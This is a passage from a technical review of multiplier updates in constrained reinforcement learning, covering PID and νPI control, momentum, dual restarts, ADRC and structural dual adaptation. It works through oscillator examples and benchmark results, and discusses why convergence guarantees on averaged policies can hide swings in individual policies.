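Achiam describes two details that the published algorithm leaves out. Cost estimates are very noisy even when the policy barely changes, so the proportional and derivative terms use moving averages, and the derivative compares costs several updates apart. In the experiments, the newest measurement had a weight of 5% in the proportional average and 10% in the derivative average, and the comparison spanned 15 updates. After a sudden jump in cost, the proportional average takes about 14 updates to reflect half of it, so smoothing brings back some of the delay that the proportional term is meant to remove. Leaving out smoothing can be worse. In their fairness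 experiment, Sohrabi and colleagues found that an unsmoothed proportional term amplified the noise and made the multipliers unstable.

Implementation details can determine whether PID control damps the swings. OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, computes λ afresh from the PID sum at each update, as the algorithm requires, but its documentation gives a formula that adds the sum to the previous λ. That formula would turn the proportional term into integral control and accumulate the integral term a second time. With the gains from the worked example, K_I = 4 and K_P = 3, the swings would grow. The code's basic mode also caps λ without capping the running total, so the total can still wind up above the cap.

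### Friction from the proportional term

To see where the damping comes from, differentiate the penalty with only its integral and proportional terms:

λ' = K_I g + K_P g', where g' = ∇gᵀx'.

In the oscillator equation of the previous section, this replaces λ' = αg, so K_I takes the place of α. Collecting terms gives

x'' + (A + K_P ∇g∇gᵀ)x' + K_I g∇g = 0.

The damping matrix A now includes the term K_P ∇g∇gᵀ. (Stooke and colleagues write it as β∇g∇gᵀ, where β is not the KL coefficient.) For any velocity x', the new term removes energy at the rate K_P(∇gᵀx')², or K_P(g')², which is never negative. It resists only movement that changes the cost. A policy can therefore still move freely in directions that raise its return at constant cost, but the term cannot damp swings in those directions.

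The 2020 paper presents this as the first proportional-integral update for a learned multiplier. Achiam's dissertation shows that it is equivalent to adding the quadratic penalty (K_P/2)g² to the objective being minimised, as Platt and Barr did in 1988 to stabilise their decoder. The penalty changes the policy's gradient by K_P g∇g, so the policy moves as if its multiplier were λ + K_P g, which is proportional-integral control. The 2020 paper had criticised the penalty method for its extra curvature term, K_P g∇²g, but the proportional-integral version contains the same term inside λ∇²g, since its λ already includes K_P g. The controller's practical advantage is that it needs no change to the policy's objective, and it leads naturally to the derivative term.

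#### The worked example with damping

Let the policy again start at x = 2 under a limit of 1, but with the penalty

λ = 4∫(x − 1)dt + 3(x − 1).

The equation of motion becomes x'' + 4x' + 4(x − 1) = 0, which has four times the friction of the original and is critically damped. Its solution is

x = 1 + (1 − t)e^(−2t).

| Time | x | Proportional part | Integral part | λ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
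| 0 | 2.000 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.455 | 1.36 | 0.70 | 2.06 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.184 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.55 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.14 | 1.14 | −0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.975 | −0.07 | 1.10 | 1.02 | −0.53 |
| 2.5 | 0.990 | −0.03 | 1.03 | 1.00 | −0.51 |

The policy falls only to about 0.975 and the score to about −0.53. The limit accounts for 0.50 of the drop in score, so the temporary loss is about 0.03, compared with 0.54 under integral control at the same K_I. Total violation also drops, from 0.81 to 0.28. The proportional term reduces both the temporary loss and the violation, whereas a slower multiplier could remove the loss only by allowing more violation.

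PID control reduces the dip by applying most of the penalty at once. The multiplier λ starts at 3 and falls as the violation shrinks, so little accumulated penalty remains when the policy reaches its limit. A small dip still occurs because of the policy's speed at the start. Critical damping prevents repeated swings, but a fast-moving policy can still cross the limit once.

With K_P = 4, x = 1 + e^(−4t), so even that crossing disappears. Raising K_P much further slows the last part of the approach. At K_P = 15, the policy is still about 0.02 over the limit at time 3, because the proportional term has removed most of the violation and the integral builds up slowly from what remains.

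The proportional term also adds damping to a system that has none. When the score is x, integral control alone makes the policy and multiplier circle their solution forever, whatever the value of K_I. With K_I = 1 and K_P = 2, the equation is x'' + 2x' + (x − 1) = 0, which is critically damped. Sohrabi and colleagues note more generally that critical damping can require a proportional term.

### Acting before the limit

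A proportional or integral term adds nothing to the penalty until the cost exceeds the limit. The derivative term K_D ∂ is positive whenever the cost is rising, so it can slow the rise before the cost reaches the limit.

Suppose the policy in the worked example starts at x = 0, below its limit of 1, with K_I = 4, K_P = 0 and K_D = 1. Until x reaches the limit, the running total stays at zero and the penalty equals x'. So x' = 2 − x − x', or x' = (2 − x)/2, which is half the speed at which x would climb with K_D = 0. As a result, x reaches the limit at time 1.39 instead of 0.69 and peaks at 1.28 instead of 1.36.

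In line 4 of the algorithm, the proportional term is negative when the cost is below the limit, so it can cancel the derivative term. If K_P = 1 and the cost is ten units under the limit, a rise of two units triggers a penalty only if K_D is above 5. With strong proportional control, a rising cost therefore triggers an early penalty only when it is already close to the limit.

In the general equations, the derivative term acts like added weight in directions that change the cost. The spring and friction stay the same, but the system responds to them more slowly in those directions. The term also adds a force that depends on the cost's curvature along the policy's path. This force pushes the cost down where it curves upwards, which helps if the policy is over its limit, but works against the correction where the cost curves downwards. Stooke and colleagues therefore warn that the derivative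 method may be prone to instability.

Their derivation treats constraints of the form g = 0, but real cost limits are inequalities. *SPPID*, which calls the 2020 rule heuristic, proves convergence for certain convex problems with a derivative term only on the equality constraints. For inequalities, the derivative term interacts with the multiplier's floor at zero, and *SPPID* leaves open how to design a PID scheme that handles this properly. The algorithm's one-sided derivative therefore rests on experiments and intuition.

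### Keeping the policy's steps steady

To keep a large λ from causing large policy steps, Stooke and colleagues divide the policy's gradient by 1 + λ. With u = λ/(1 + λ), it becomes

(1 − u)∇J − u∇J_C.

The two weights always add up to 1. At λ = 1 they are equal, and at λ = 9 the reward gradient has a weight of 0.1 and the cost gradient 0.9. Dividing by a positive number does not change which policy is best for a given λ.

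The rescaling also slows the policy relative to the multiplier. In the worked example, the rescaled policy moves at half its former speed near the solution, where λ = 1, so integral control avoids swings only if K_I is at most 0.125, half the earlier value. Strong penalties also slow learning from reward, so return may recover slowly while λ is high. Stooke and colleagues used the rescaling for their integral-control baseline too, so it does not explain the differences they found between controllers.

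Reward and cost had separate critics, which keeps the value estimates usable when λ changes, but the critics shared parameters with the policy network. Rapid changes in the policy could therefore disturb the estimates directly.

### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested the controllers with PPO in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves around an open floor. The robot earns a small reward for moving towards its goal and a large one for reaching it. It incurs a cost when it touches a hazard, though the contact doesn't necessarily slow it down. Hazards appear in new places in every episode and often lie in the robot's way, so reward and safety conflict.

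Each task name combines a robot, a task and a difficulty level. In DoggoButton1, for example, a four-legged robot with 12 joints has to press buttons at the first difficulty level. The experiments also used a wheeled robot called Car and a simple robot called Point. All policies started untrained, and the researchers chose the gains by hand.

#### Swings in cost and return

With integral control alone, cost oscillated or overshot in most environments and took a long time to settle. Individual DoggoButton1 runs used cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, all with K_I = 0.01. Without a proportional term, both cost and return oscillated. Setting K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at all four limits, and the return remained good.

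This is direct evidence of the kind of dip that the oscillator predicts. The return rose and fell along with the cost while the task stayed the same. Changing the controller reduced both oscillations, so ordinary training noise is an unlikely explanation. But the paper shows individual runs and does not measure how deep the drops in return were or how long they lasted.

#### The sweep of integral gains

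In DoggoGoal2, with a cost limit of 50, the researchers tried five values of K_I from 0.0001 to 1, each with K_P at 0, 0.25 and 1. Under integral control alone (K_P = 0), a larger K_I made the cost swings smaller and faster until they disappeared, but it also lowered the return. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most of the swings shrank to the level of the noise once K_I was above 0.0001. Returns stayed relatively high while K_I was below 0.1.

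To summarise violations over a whole run, they added up the excess cost at every update:

Σ max(0, cost − d).

Violation is measured by summing the cost above the limit over all training updates. Ten updates at a cost of 60 under a limit of 50 add 100 to this sum, and ten updates at a cost of 40 add nothing. In a plot of the sum against final return, where each point averages four runs, proportional-integral control reached combinations of high return and low violation that integral control did not reach at any K_I.

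The same measure improved in PointGoal1, CarButton1 and DoggoButton1, whose cost limits were 25, 50 and 200. In all four environments, the advantage held for K_I below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. A practitioner could therefore choose K_I from a wider range without causing large violations.

These numbers are weaker evidence about temporary losses of return. The sum excludes periods when the policy is needlessly cautious, which is when overshoot causes a dip, and final return excludes everything before the end. A run with a deep dip and a full recovery could therefore score well on both. Four runs per setting is also a small sample, and later comparisons were less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. *Towards a Practical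 Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), a revision of their earlier study, found that no update rule was consistently best.

#### A penalty that jumps between extremes

To find out why a large K_I lowered returns, Stooke and colleagues compared three controllers in DoggoButton1 at a cost limit of 200. One used integral control with K_I = 0.001, another added a proportional term, and the third used integral control with K_I = 0.1. The controller with K_I = 0.1 removed the cost swings, but its penalty weight u jumped between extremes during the first 500 updates, and its long-term return was lower. The proportional-integral controller also mostly damped the swings, but it held u fairly steady and kept the return high.

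The researchers attribute the loss to the fluctuating penalty. When u is close to 1, the update almost ignores reward, so the policy improves at its task only in some updates. With a steady penalty, it can learn from reward in every update.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the jumps. For a fixed policy with cost c and cost limit d, the multiplier λ is chosen to minimise λ(d − c) between zero and some maximum. This expression is linear in λ, so the solution is zero when c is below the limit and the maximum when c is above it. Gradual updates smooth out this switching, but a very large K_I plausibly brings it back, since a few updates are then enough to move λ from one end of its range to the other.

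#### Why a faster multiplier calmed the cost

When the worked example starts from a violation, a larger K_I makes the swings deeper and does not make them die away sooner. In DoggoGoal2, however, the cost swings shrank with a larger K_I. The experiments do not show why, but two features of the small models suggest possible reasons.

One is the starting point: the untrained robots probably approached the limit from below, where a fast multiplier keeps violations small.

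The other is the multiplier's floor at zero, which matters most when there is little friction. If the score is x and nothing damps the motion, any swing large enough to push λ to zero ends in the same cycle, in which λ moves between 0 and 2 and x moves by 1/√K_I either side of the limit. Each cycle lasts 2π/√K_I. Raising K_I from 1 to 100 therefore cuts the swing in x from 1 to 0.1 and the period from 6.3 to 0.63, but λ still moves between 0 and 2.

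This resembles the Safety Gym results, where the cost swings became smaller and faster but the penalty kept changing sharply. Noise would widen the penalty's range further, because a large K_I turns every measurement error into a large change in λ.

The lower returns could come from the lost reward learning or from noise at the floor, which keeps the average penalty higher than needed to meet the limit. The cycle does not explain them, since x still averages 1. Training may have been unstable even when the cost curve is steady.

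### Adjusting for the scale of rewards

The right gains depend on the units of reward. If every reward is ten times larger, the best permitted policy stays the same, but the penalty needed to hold it at the limit is also ten times larger. In the worked example, λ would have to settle at 10 instead of 1, and with the same K_I, the integral term would reach that value only after ten times as much accumulated violation. Stooke and colleagues note that the balance between reward and cost can also shift considerably within a single run, so gains that suit the start of training may not suit the end.

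Their solution multiplies the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths:

s = |∇J| / |∇J_C|,

which makes the policy's gradient (1 − u)∇J − us∇J_C. At λ = 1, reward and cost then pull equally hard, whatever their units. The ratio also brings the final multiplier close to 1. At a solution where the limit binds, the pulls cancel, so ∇J = λ*∇J_C for the ordinary multiplier λ*. The ratio s equals λ* at that point, and the rescaled multiplier only has to be 1.

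An experiment in PointGoal1 tested this by multiplying the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10, with a cost limit of 25, K_I = 0.001 and K_P = 0.1. Without the ratio, the three versions learned very differently. With tenfold rewards, training went as if all the gains were ten times smaller, and λ had not levelled off by the end. With the ratio, the curves for cost, return and λ were nearly identical at all three reward scales. Tests with integral control in PointGoal1 and in the harder DoggoGoal2 gave similar results.

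The ratio can also be based on how far each objective would move the policy's behaviour, measured by KL divergence. This version worked, but less uniformly than the ratio of gradient lengths.

The ratio makes a given set of gains easier to transfer between tasks, but the gains still need tuning, and *CSPO* notes that PID control adds more of them. The ratio could also be unreliable for a policy that rarely incurs any cost, because the cost gradient would be close to zero and a small measurement error could change s a great deal. The main PID experiments left s at 1, so the damping they showed did not depend on the ratio.

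## Later tests of PID control and other multiplier updates

Stooke and colleagues chose their gains by hand and tried them on only a few tasks, so their results don't show how well PID control works elsewhere. Later comparisons with the basic multiplier update have had mixed results. Researchers have also proposed new updates, several of which make the penalty depend less on past violations.

### Fixed and automatic multipliers on four tasks

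In October 2025, Spoor and colleagues compared three ways of setting the multiplier: a fixed value, the basic update, and PI control, which is PID control without the derivative term. They trained policies with PPO on four tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In each task, a simple robot that could turn and drive had to keep its average cost at or below 25 while circling inside a boundary (Circle1), reaching goals (Goal1), pressing buttons (Button1) or pushing an object (Push1).

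The researchers first mapped the trade-off between return and cost. For each task, they trained policies at 25 fixed values of λ, with ten random seeds per value and ten million steps per run, and averaged the results over the last 5% of training. The value of λ at which cost met its limit rose with difficulty from Circle1 to Button1, then dropped for Push1, the hardest task. Task difficulty was therefore not a reliable guide to choosing λ, and setting it too high would have lowered the return.

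The basic update required no such guess. Its final return matched that of the best fixed multiplier in Circle1 and Goal1 and exceeded it in Button1 and Push1. The researchers attribute the advantage to a different course of training, in which the policy pursues reward before it meets the limit. However, the Push1 runs had not fully converged, so some of the gap there could reflect faster learning.

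They also varied the cost limit from 10 to 200 and found that final return rose almost linearly with cost. This could help explain why λ is so hard to set. If every extra unit of cost brings the same extra return b, the penalised objective favours the highest possible cost when λ is below b and the lowest when it is above. Nothing holds the policy at a cost in between, as in the oscillator without damping. This is only a rough explanation, because real tasks are not perfectly linear.

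### The basic update against PI control

The second experiment compared the basic update with PI control over longer runs, using six seeds. In the table, "best return" is the highest return while the policy was within its limit. "Violations" is the share of training steps over the limit after the policy first reached it.

| Task | Best return, basic update | Best return, PI control | Violations, basic update | Violations, PI control |
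|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 46.99 | 47.82 | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal1 | 18.76 | limit never reached | 47.3% | limit never reached |
| Button1 | 5.23 | 4.17 | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push1 | 3.04 | 3.63 | 20.8% | 2.2% |

PI control kept λ much steadier in all four tasks. It also greatly reduced violations in Circle1 and Push1. In Button1, however, violations rose slightly and the best return was 20% lower, and in Goal1 PI control never brought the cost down to the limit. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control does not work reliably without tuning for each task.

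This is a weak test of PI control because it used only one setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. The basic update had a step size of 0.035. If the cost is 25 units over its limit, the basic update adds 0.875 to λ, while the integral term adds only 0.0025. At that rate, λ needs 400 updates to rise by 1, or eight million training steps if it is updated once per batch of 20,000. Such a slow multiplier could by itself explain both the steady λ and the failure in Goal1.

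The proportional term was weak too. The ratio K_P/K_I is the number of updates a constant violation must last before the integral term matches the proportional term. It was 1 here, compared with 100 in the DoggoButton1 runs where Stooke and colleagues damped the swings. The experiment therefore mostly compared a fast integral controller with a very slow one. It is good evidence that PI control can do worse than the basic update when the gains are unsuitable, but it provides little evidence of how PI control performs with suitable gains.

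The measures in the table, like those in the original PID experiments, don't capture temporary dips. They fit the researchers' suggestion that engineers could deploy the best policy saved during training, but they can't show whether PI control made dips shallower.

In another comparison, PID control clearly outperformed the basic update. Yu and colleagues list archived results from HASARD, a benchmark with six tasks at three difficulty levels, in which the policy sees its surroundings as first-person images. PID control had a higher average return in all 18 settings and a lower average cost in 16. At the hardest level of Remedy Rush, for instance, PID control had a return of 13.5 and a cost of 5.1, while the basic update had a return of 8.0 and a cost of 9.7. The cost limit was 5. The archive has only about three runs per method in each setting, but chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent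 difference across settings.

Zhang and colleagues' paper on disturbance rejection has less favourable results. In four tasks with simulated cars, PID control violated the limit less often than the basic update in two and more often in two. All four differences were smaller than the spread between seeds. PID control can therefore help well beyond the original experiments, but its benefit depends on the task and the gains.

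### Smoothing the error signal

Sohrabi and colleagues call their version of PI control νPI. It applies the proportional term to a moving average of the violation:

ξ_t = νξ_(t−1) + (1 − ν)e_t

λ_(t+1) = λ_0 + κ_p ξ_t + κ_i(e_0 + e_1 + … + e_t)

Here e_t is the violation at update t, ξ_t is its moving average, and κ_p and κ_i are the proportional and integral gains. With ν = 0 there is no smoothing, and the method is ordinary PI control. With ν = 0.99, each new measurement makes up 1% of the average. Stooke and colleagues had already smoothed their proportional term in practice, so the main advance is the analysis of why this kind of update works.

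At each update, λ changes by

κ_i e_t + κ_p(ξ_t − ξ_(t−1)).

The first part is the basic update. The second part raises λ faster when the violation grows, and slows or reverses the rise when the violation shrinks. Suppose κ_i = 0.01, κ_p = 0.1 and ν = 0, and the violation drops from 10 to 8. The basic update would raise λ by 0.08, but νPI lowers it by 0.12 because the violation is shrinking quickly, even though the policy is still over its limit.

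Smoothing matters most when measurements are noisy. In the fairness experiment, an unsmoothed proportional term had made the multipliers unstable. With smoothing (ν = 0.99), νPI reached a training accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 89% for the basic update. Both ended with a largest violation of about 1.7%, so the extra accuracy did not come from looser enforcement.

Another experiment suggests that multipliers can swing without a loss of capability. The researchers trained a linear classifier to separate two species of iris, with a constraint for each flower. After tuning, νPI was the only method whose multipliers settled at their correct values. But every method that did not diverge, including those whose multipliers kept swinging, classified all the flowers correctly.

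### Why momentum makes overshoot worse

Moskovitz and colleagues found that momentum kept their multipliers high for too long, and its update rule helps explain why. With a step size η and a momentum coefficient μ, the rule is

φ ← μφ + ηe

λ ← λ + φ

where φ is the change in λ at each update. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that this is a special case of νPI with ν = μ and the gains

κ_i = η/(1 − μ), κ_p = −ημ/(1 − μ)².

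For any positive μ, the proportional gain is negative, so it removes friction from the oscillator instead of adding it as a positive gain would. For example, η = 0.01 and μ = 0.9 give κ_i = 0.1 and κ_p = −0.9. The multiplier then rises faster while the violation is shrinking and more slowly while it is growing, which is the opposite of what damping requires.

Momentum acts much like a delay of μ/(1 − μ) updates, or nine updates when μ = 0.9. In the worked example with α = 4 and a policy learning rate of 0.01, this delay slows the decay of the swings from e^(−0.5t) to about e^(−0.32t), if κ_i stays the same. The swings grow when μ is above about 0.97.

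A negative μ makes the proportional gain positive, but at most half the integral gain. In the researchers' tests on image classifiers, νPI used proportional gains at least 2,000 times as large as its integral gain. That difference may explain why negative momentum usually overshot about as much as no momentum.

### Measuring the capability lost to overshoot

Those tests measure the harm from overshoot most directly. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to sort the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes while limiting the network's density, the share of its connections in use. Comparing methods under the same limit separates the harm caused by overshoot from the harm caused by the limit itself.

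The table gives the results when each layer had its own limit, averaged over five runs. "Excess cut" is the range across layers, in percentage points below the limit.

| Density limit | Excess cut, basic update | Test accuracy, basic update | Test accuracy, νPI | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5.2 to 27.8 | 84.1% | 86.2% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 14.2 to 29.7 | 77.5% | 83.6% | 6.1 |
| 30% | 17.0 to 24.8 | 72.7% | 82.0% | 9.3 |

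The paper's main text labels the first row's figures as results for a 30% limit, apparently by mistake. The appendix lists the same figures under 70% and gives the largest cut, 27.8 points, as 39.6% of the limit, which fits only a 70% limit. Overshoot at the 30% limit therefore reduced accuracy by about nine points, not two.

With νPI, the layers ended between 1.7 points below and 0.3 points above their limits. Test accuracy at 30% varied considerably between runs. Training accuracy was more consistent, averaging 81.8% with the basic update and 89.8% with νPI, each with a standard deviation below half a point.

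Accuracy losses were much smaller with a single density limit for the whole network. At limits of 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%, νPI's test accuracy was 0.3, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.5 points higher than the basic update's. The basic update still cut density 13 to 17 points too far at the first three limits. Perhaps training could remove the least useful connections anywhere in the network, whereas separate limits forced excessive cuts in every layer. The same amount of overshoot can have very different effects on capability.

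These losses remained after 200 passes through the data. The networks had regained some capacity by then, so the temporary loss was probably larger, but the final accuracies do not show it. The comparison also somewhat favours νPI, because its κ_p was adjusted to the limit while the basic update kept a step size from earlier work. A slower multiplier might have overshot less.

### Resetting the multiplier to zero

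Sohrabi and colleagues also tested dual restarts, an earlier remedy that sets λ to zero as soon as the cost falls below its limit, so the accumulated penalty stops pushing the policy. With a 30% limit on each layer, networks trained this way reached a test accuracy of 82.9%, about the same as with νPI, though some layers ended almost a percentage point over the limit.

But a policy often needs a penalty to stay at its limit, and in the worked example that penalty is λ = 1. Suppose α = 4 and λ returns to zero whenever x drops below 1. Without a penalty, x climbs to 1.36 before the growing multiplier brings it back to 1, and then λ resets and the cycle repeats. The score never falls below −0.50, so there is no dip, but x averages about 1.22 and the violations never end.

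Noise, rounding errors and brief periods within the limit can all trigger resets at the wrong time. Dual restarts suited density because the researchers could calculate it exactly. Mistaken resets would be much more likely in reinforcement learning, where the cost is only an estimate.

### Estimating disturbances and moving the target

Three proposals from 2026 change the multiplier update more thoroughly. All three use public benchmarks, but the only evidence that they improve on earlier methods comes from their developers' experiments. None of the three papers measures how deep the dips in return were or how long they lasted.

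The first uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique for controlling machines without an accurate model of them. It treats everything the controller can't predict as a single disturbance, estimates it and tries to cancel it. In the version by Zhang and colleagues, the disturbance f covers the noise in cost estimates and the effects of a changing policy. The algorithm infers it from how the cost moves, and under the paper's model the estimate f̂ follows

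f̂' = ω(f − f̂),

so a larger ω makes it catch up faster.

The method also replaces the fixed limit with a moving target r, which starts at the current cost and approaches the limit smoothly. If the cost starts at a steady 85, the limit is 25 and the target's speed setting is 0.1, the target is 69 after 10 units of time, 37 after 30 and 27 after 50. A policy that starts far over its limit, which caused the deepest dips in the worked example, therefore faces a gradually rising demand instead of a large immediate penalty.

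With e for the gap between the cost and its target, and a and b for two gains, the complete rule is

λ = (a + ωb)e + (b + ω)e' + ωa∫e dt − r''.

If the target stays at the limit, r'' is zero and this is PID control with the gains written differently. The practical differences are the moving target and a procedure that adjusts ω during training. In RacecarGoal, a task in which a simulated racing car has to reach goals, the researchers removed each of these in turn:

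| Method, with PPO | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|
| Basic update | 84.4% |
| PID control | 79.3% |
| ADRC without the moving target | 65.4% |
| ADRC without automatic adjustment of ω | 54.1% |
| Full ADRC | 33.1% |

The paper's abstract reports reductions of up to 74% in the violation rate, 89% in the size of violations and 67% in average cost. These figures match a comparison in RacecarGoal between PID control and the best setting of one gain. In a broader comparison on the same task, with five seeds, the violation rate was 72.3% with PID control and 47.1% with ADRC, a reduction of 35%. ADRC still needs tuning. Lowering the gain a from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the violation rate from 70.0% to 33.1% to 20.4%.

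Some of the other results are hard to interpret because most of the numbers that the main comparison gives for a task called CarPush appear in the appendix under CarGoal, some with the results for the basic update and PID control swapped. The RacecarGoal numbers don't have this problem.

ADRC sometimes reduced violations by making the policy more cautious than its limit required, so a controller that removes the swings can still leave a lasting loss of return. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move without going too fast, average return with PPO was 15% lower under ADRC than under PID control. With TRPO, a related algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, it was 25% lower, and average cost was 12.0 instead of 24.4. In Swimmer, return was 11% lower with PPO but 29% higher with TRPO.

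### A penalty without memory

The basic update, PID control and ADRC all accumulate past violations. Yu and colleagues drop this accumulation in structural dual adaptation, which computes λ afresh from each batch of episodes. To avoid the jumps between zero and the maximum that come from minimising the Lagrangian over λ, their method minimises a curved function instead:

τ log E[e^((R − λC)/τ)] + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2k).

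R and C are the return and cost of a single episode, E is the average over episodes, c is the average cost, and τ and k are settings. The last term gives the function a single lowest point that moves smoothly as the policy changes. Between zero and its cap, λ then satisfies

λ = k(c + m − d).

m is another average of cost that gives more weight to episodes with a high return after the penalty. If every episode has the same cost, m equals c and the rule becomes λ = k(2c − d). With k = 0.1 and a limit of d = 25, the penalty is zero until the cost passes 12.5, then rises to 1.5 at a cost of 20 and 2.5 at the limit. A mild penalty therefore applies well before any violation, and it falls as soon as the cost does.

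Dropping the memory has a price. In the worked example, the rule gives λ = k(2x − 1), and the policy settles without any swing at

x = (2 + k)/(1 + 2k).

The policy settles exactly at the limit of 1 only when k = 1. At k = 0.5 it settles at 1.25 and stays over the limit, while at k = 2 it settles at 0.8 and stays more cautious than necessary. An integral term would correct either error over time. The paper proves that its method can reach the best permitted policy only if k has a value that depends on the correct multiplier, which is not known in advance.

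The researchers tested the method with PPO on simulated robots that had to run without exceeding a speed limit. On the four-legged Ant, the share of updates over the cost limit fell from 38.7% with the basic update to 6.7%, and return stayed about the same. On the two-legged Walker2d, it fell from 41.7% to 13.0%, and return was 5.5% higher. They did not test PID control on these tasks.

On average, the multiplier moved at least ten times as far per update as under the basic update, so a steady cost does not require a steady multiplier. This seems at odds with the DoggoButton1 runs, where a rapidly changing penalty went with a lower return, but that penalty jumped between extremes, while λ never came near its cap on Ant or Walker2d.

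On HASARD, structural dual adaptation was the only method to keep average cost within the limit in all 18 settings. In each setting, it also had the highest return among the methods that met the limit. These comparisons are less reliable because they compare five new runs with archived ones. At the easiest level of the task Armament Burden, structural dual adaptation earned a return of 19.5, about twice the 9.7 that PPO earned with no cost limit. Since a limit normally reduces the achievable return, other differences between the new and archived runs may account for part of the gain.

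### A separate penalty for each state

The multiplier-network paper by Zhang and colleagues makes two changes to damp the stronger swings that come with a separate multiplier for each state.

The first is a quadratic penalty, the same addition that Platt and Barr used in 1988. With F(s) for the violation expected from state s onwards and ρ for the strength of the penalty, the policy behaves as if the multiplier in that state were

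max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)).

The second part of the sum responds to violations immediately, like a proportional term, while the network catches up. The algorithm raises ρ by 1% at a time, up to a maximum of 5, while violations remain too large.

The second change is in how the network learns. Earlier methods adjusted its parameters to raise λ in states with a violation. States without a violation had no influence on these updates, so their multipliers could drift. The new method trains the network to match a target for each state, given by the expression above. When a state exactly meets the constraint, F(s) is zero and the target is the current multiplier, so training resists the drift.

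The researchers combined these changes with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, and tested the new method on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each. It had the best overall balance of return and cost, and its curves swung much less than those of an ordinary multiplier network. The swings grew again when the researchers went back to the earlier way of training the network but kept the quadratic penalty. PID control of a single multiplier only partly reduced the swings and often lowered return.

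The paper presents these results only as curves, with no table of returns, costs or violation rates, so it is hard to compare the size of the improvement with that of other methods. It also proves that the multipliers converge, assuming that the return is concave in the policy, that the expected violations are convex in the policy, and that the networks can represent every function exactly. Deep networks do not satisfy these assumptions in general.

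## What convergence guarantees say about policies along the way

Many constrained training methods have convergence proofs, but these often concern the average of all the policies from a run. The individual policies can keep swinging between violating the constraints and being needlessly cautious while their average approaches the best permitted policy. Since 2023, researchers have also proved results about the final policy and about the total violation during training, though mostly for small problems.

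### Averages and last iterates

Suppose a robot can drive either carefully or fast in each episode. Driving carefully gives a return of 70 and a cost of 15, while driving fast gives a return of 90 and a cost of 35. The limit on average cost is 25. The best permitted policy drives fast in half the episodes, for an average return of 80.

No fixed multiplier singles out this policy. At λ = 1, both styles score 55 after the penalty, so every mixture of them does equally well. A lower λ favours always driving fast, and a higher one always driving carefully. An adaptive multiplier can therefore push the robot from one extreme to the other. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) explains that this problem is common because the best policy under a cost limit often has to choose at random, whereas for any fixed reward there is a best policy that doesn't.

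If a run contains equally many fast and careful policies, their average cost is 25 and their average return is 80. Average-iterate convergence means that the average over all policies so far approaches a solution as training continues. Last-iterate convergence means that the newest policy itself approaches a solution. Game theory guarantees average-iterate convergence for standard primal-dual updates, but not last-iterate convergence.

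To use the average, an engineer would save every policy and draw one at random before each episode. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that this takes a lot of memory and that the limit holds only on average over the draw. In the example, half of the draws give a policy that exceeds the limit by 10.

For a small problem, a single policy can replace the mixture. The calculation uses each policy's occupancy measure, the share of time it spends in each state taking each action. Return and cost are weighted sums of these shares, so averaging the shares averages the return and the cost exactly. Dividing each averaged share by the total for its state then gives the single policy's action probabilities. This doesn't work for a large network because there are too many states to list the shares.

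Averaging the network's weights cannot replace the mixture, because return and cost are not linear in the weights. Suppose a weight z sets the robot's probability of driving fast through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A policy with z = 10 almost always drives fast, and one with z = −4 almost always drives carefully. Their average cost is about 25, but the average weight, z = 3, gives p = 0.95 and a cost of 34. Two deep networks can also behave identically with their internal units in a different order, and a network with the average of their weights may then behave like neither. Moskovitz and colleagues call weight averaging ineffective for deep policies. An engineer could train a new network to imitate the mixture, but the guarantee would not cover errors in the imitation.

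Averaging over runs can also hide swings. In *ReLOAD*, a simulated two-legged robot had to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The learning curve looked stable when averaged over several runs, but within a single run the robot switched between walking normally and lying on the ground, and training often ended at one of these extremes.

Last-iterate convergence is a stronger guarantee, but it does not rule out a dip. In the earlier oscillator example with α = 4, the policy converges, but its score first falls 0.54 below the final value.

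### Errors that cancel

Regret measures how much a learning algorithm loses over a whole run, compared with the best permitted policy π*. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two versions. For policies π_1 to π_T, written here with a cost limit, the weak regrets add up signed errors:

return: Σ (J(π*) − J(π_t))

constraint: Σ (J_C(π_t) − d)

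The strong regrets add up only the positive parts:

return: Σ max(0, J(π*) − J(π_t))

constraint: Σ max(0, J_C(π_t) − d)

With several constraints, the constraint regret is the largest of the separate sums. Stooke and colleagues compared controllers by their total excess cost, which estimates the strong constraint regret.

Suppose the robot alternates between careful and fast episodes, so its costs alternate between 15 and 35 against the limit of 25. The constraint errors of −10 and +10 cancel, so the weak constraint regret is zero after 1,000 episodes. The strong constraint regret is 5,000, because the 500 fast policies each exceeded the limit by 10. The returns also cancel around the best permitted return of 80, so the weak return regret is zero, but the strong return regret is 5,000 because the 500 careful policies each fell short by 10. Both weak regrets are therefore zero even though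 half the policies are unsafe and the other half are too cautious.

Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the average error per episode approaches zero. In the example, the strong regrets grow linearly, by 5 per episode. The standard guarantees for primal-dual methods are sublinear bounds on weak regret, so they permit linear growth in strong regret.

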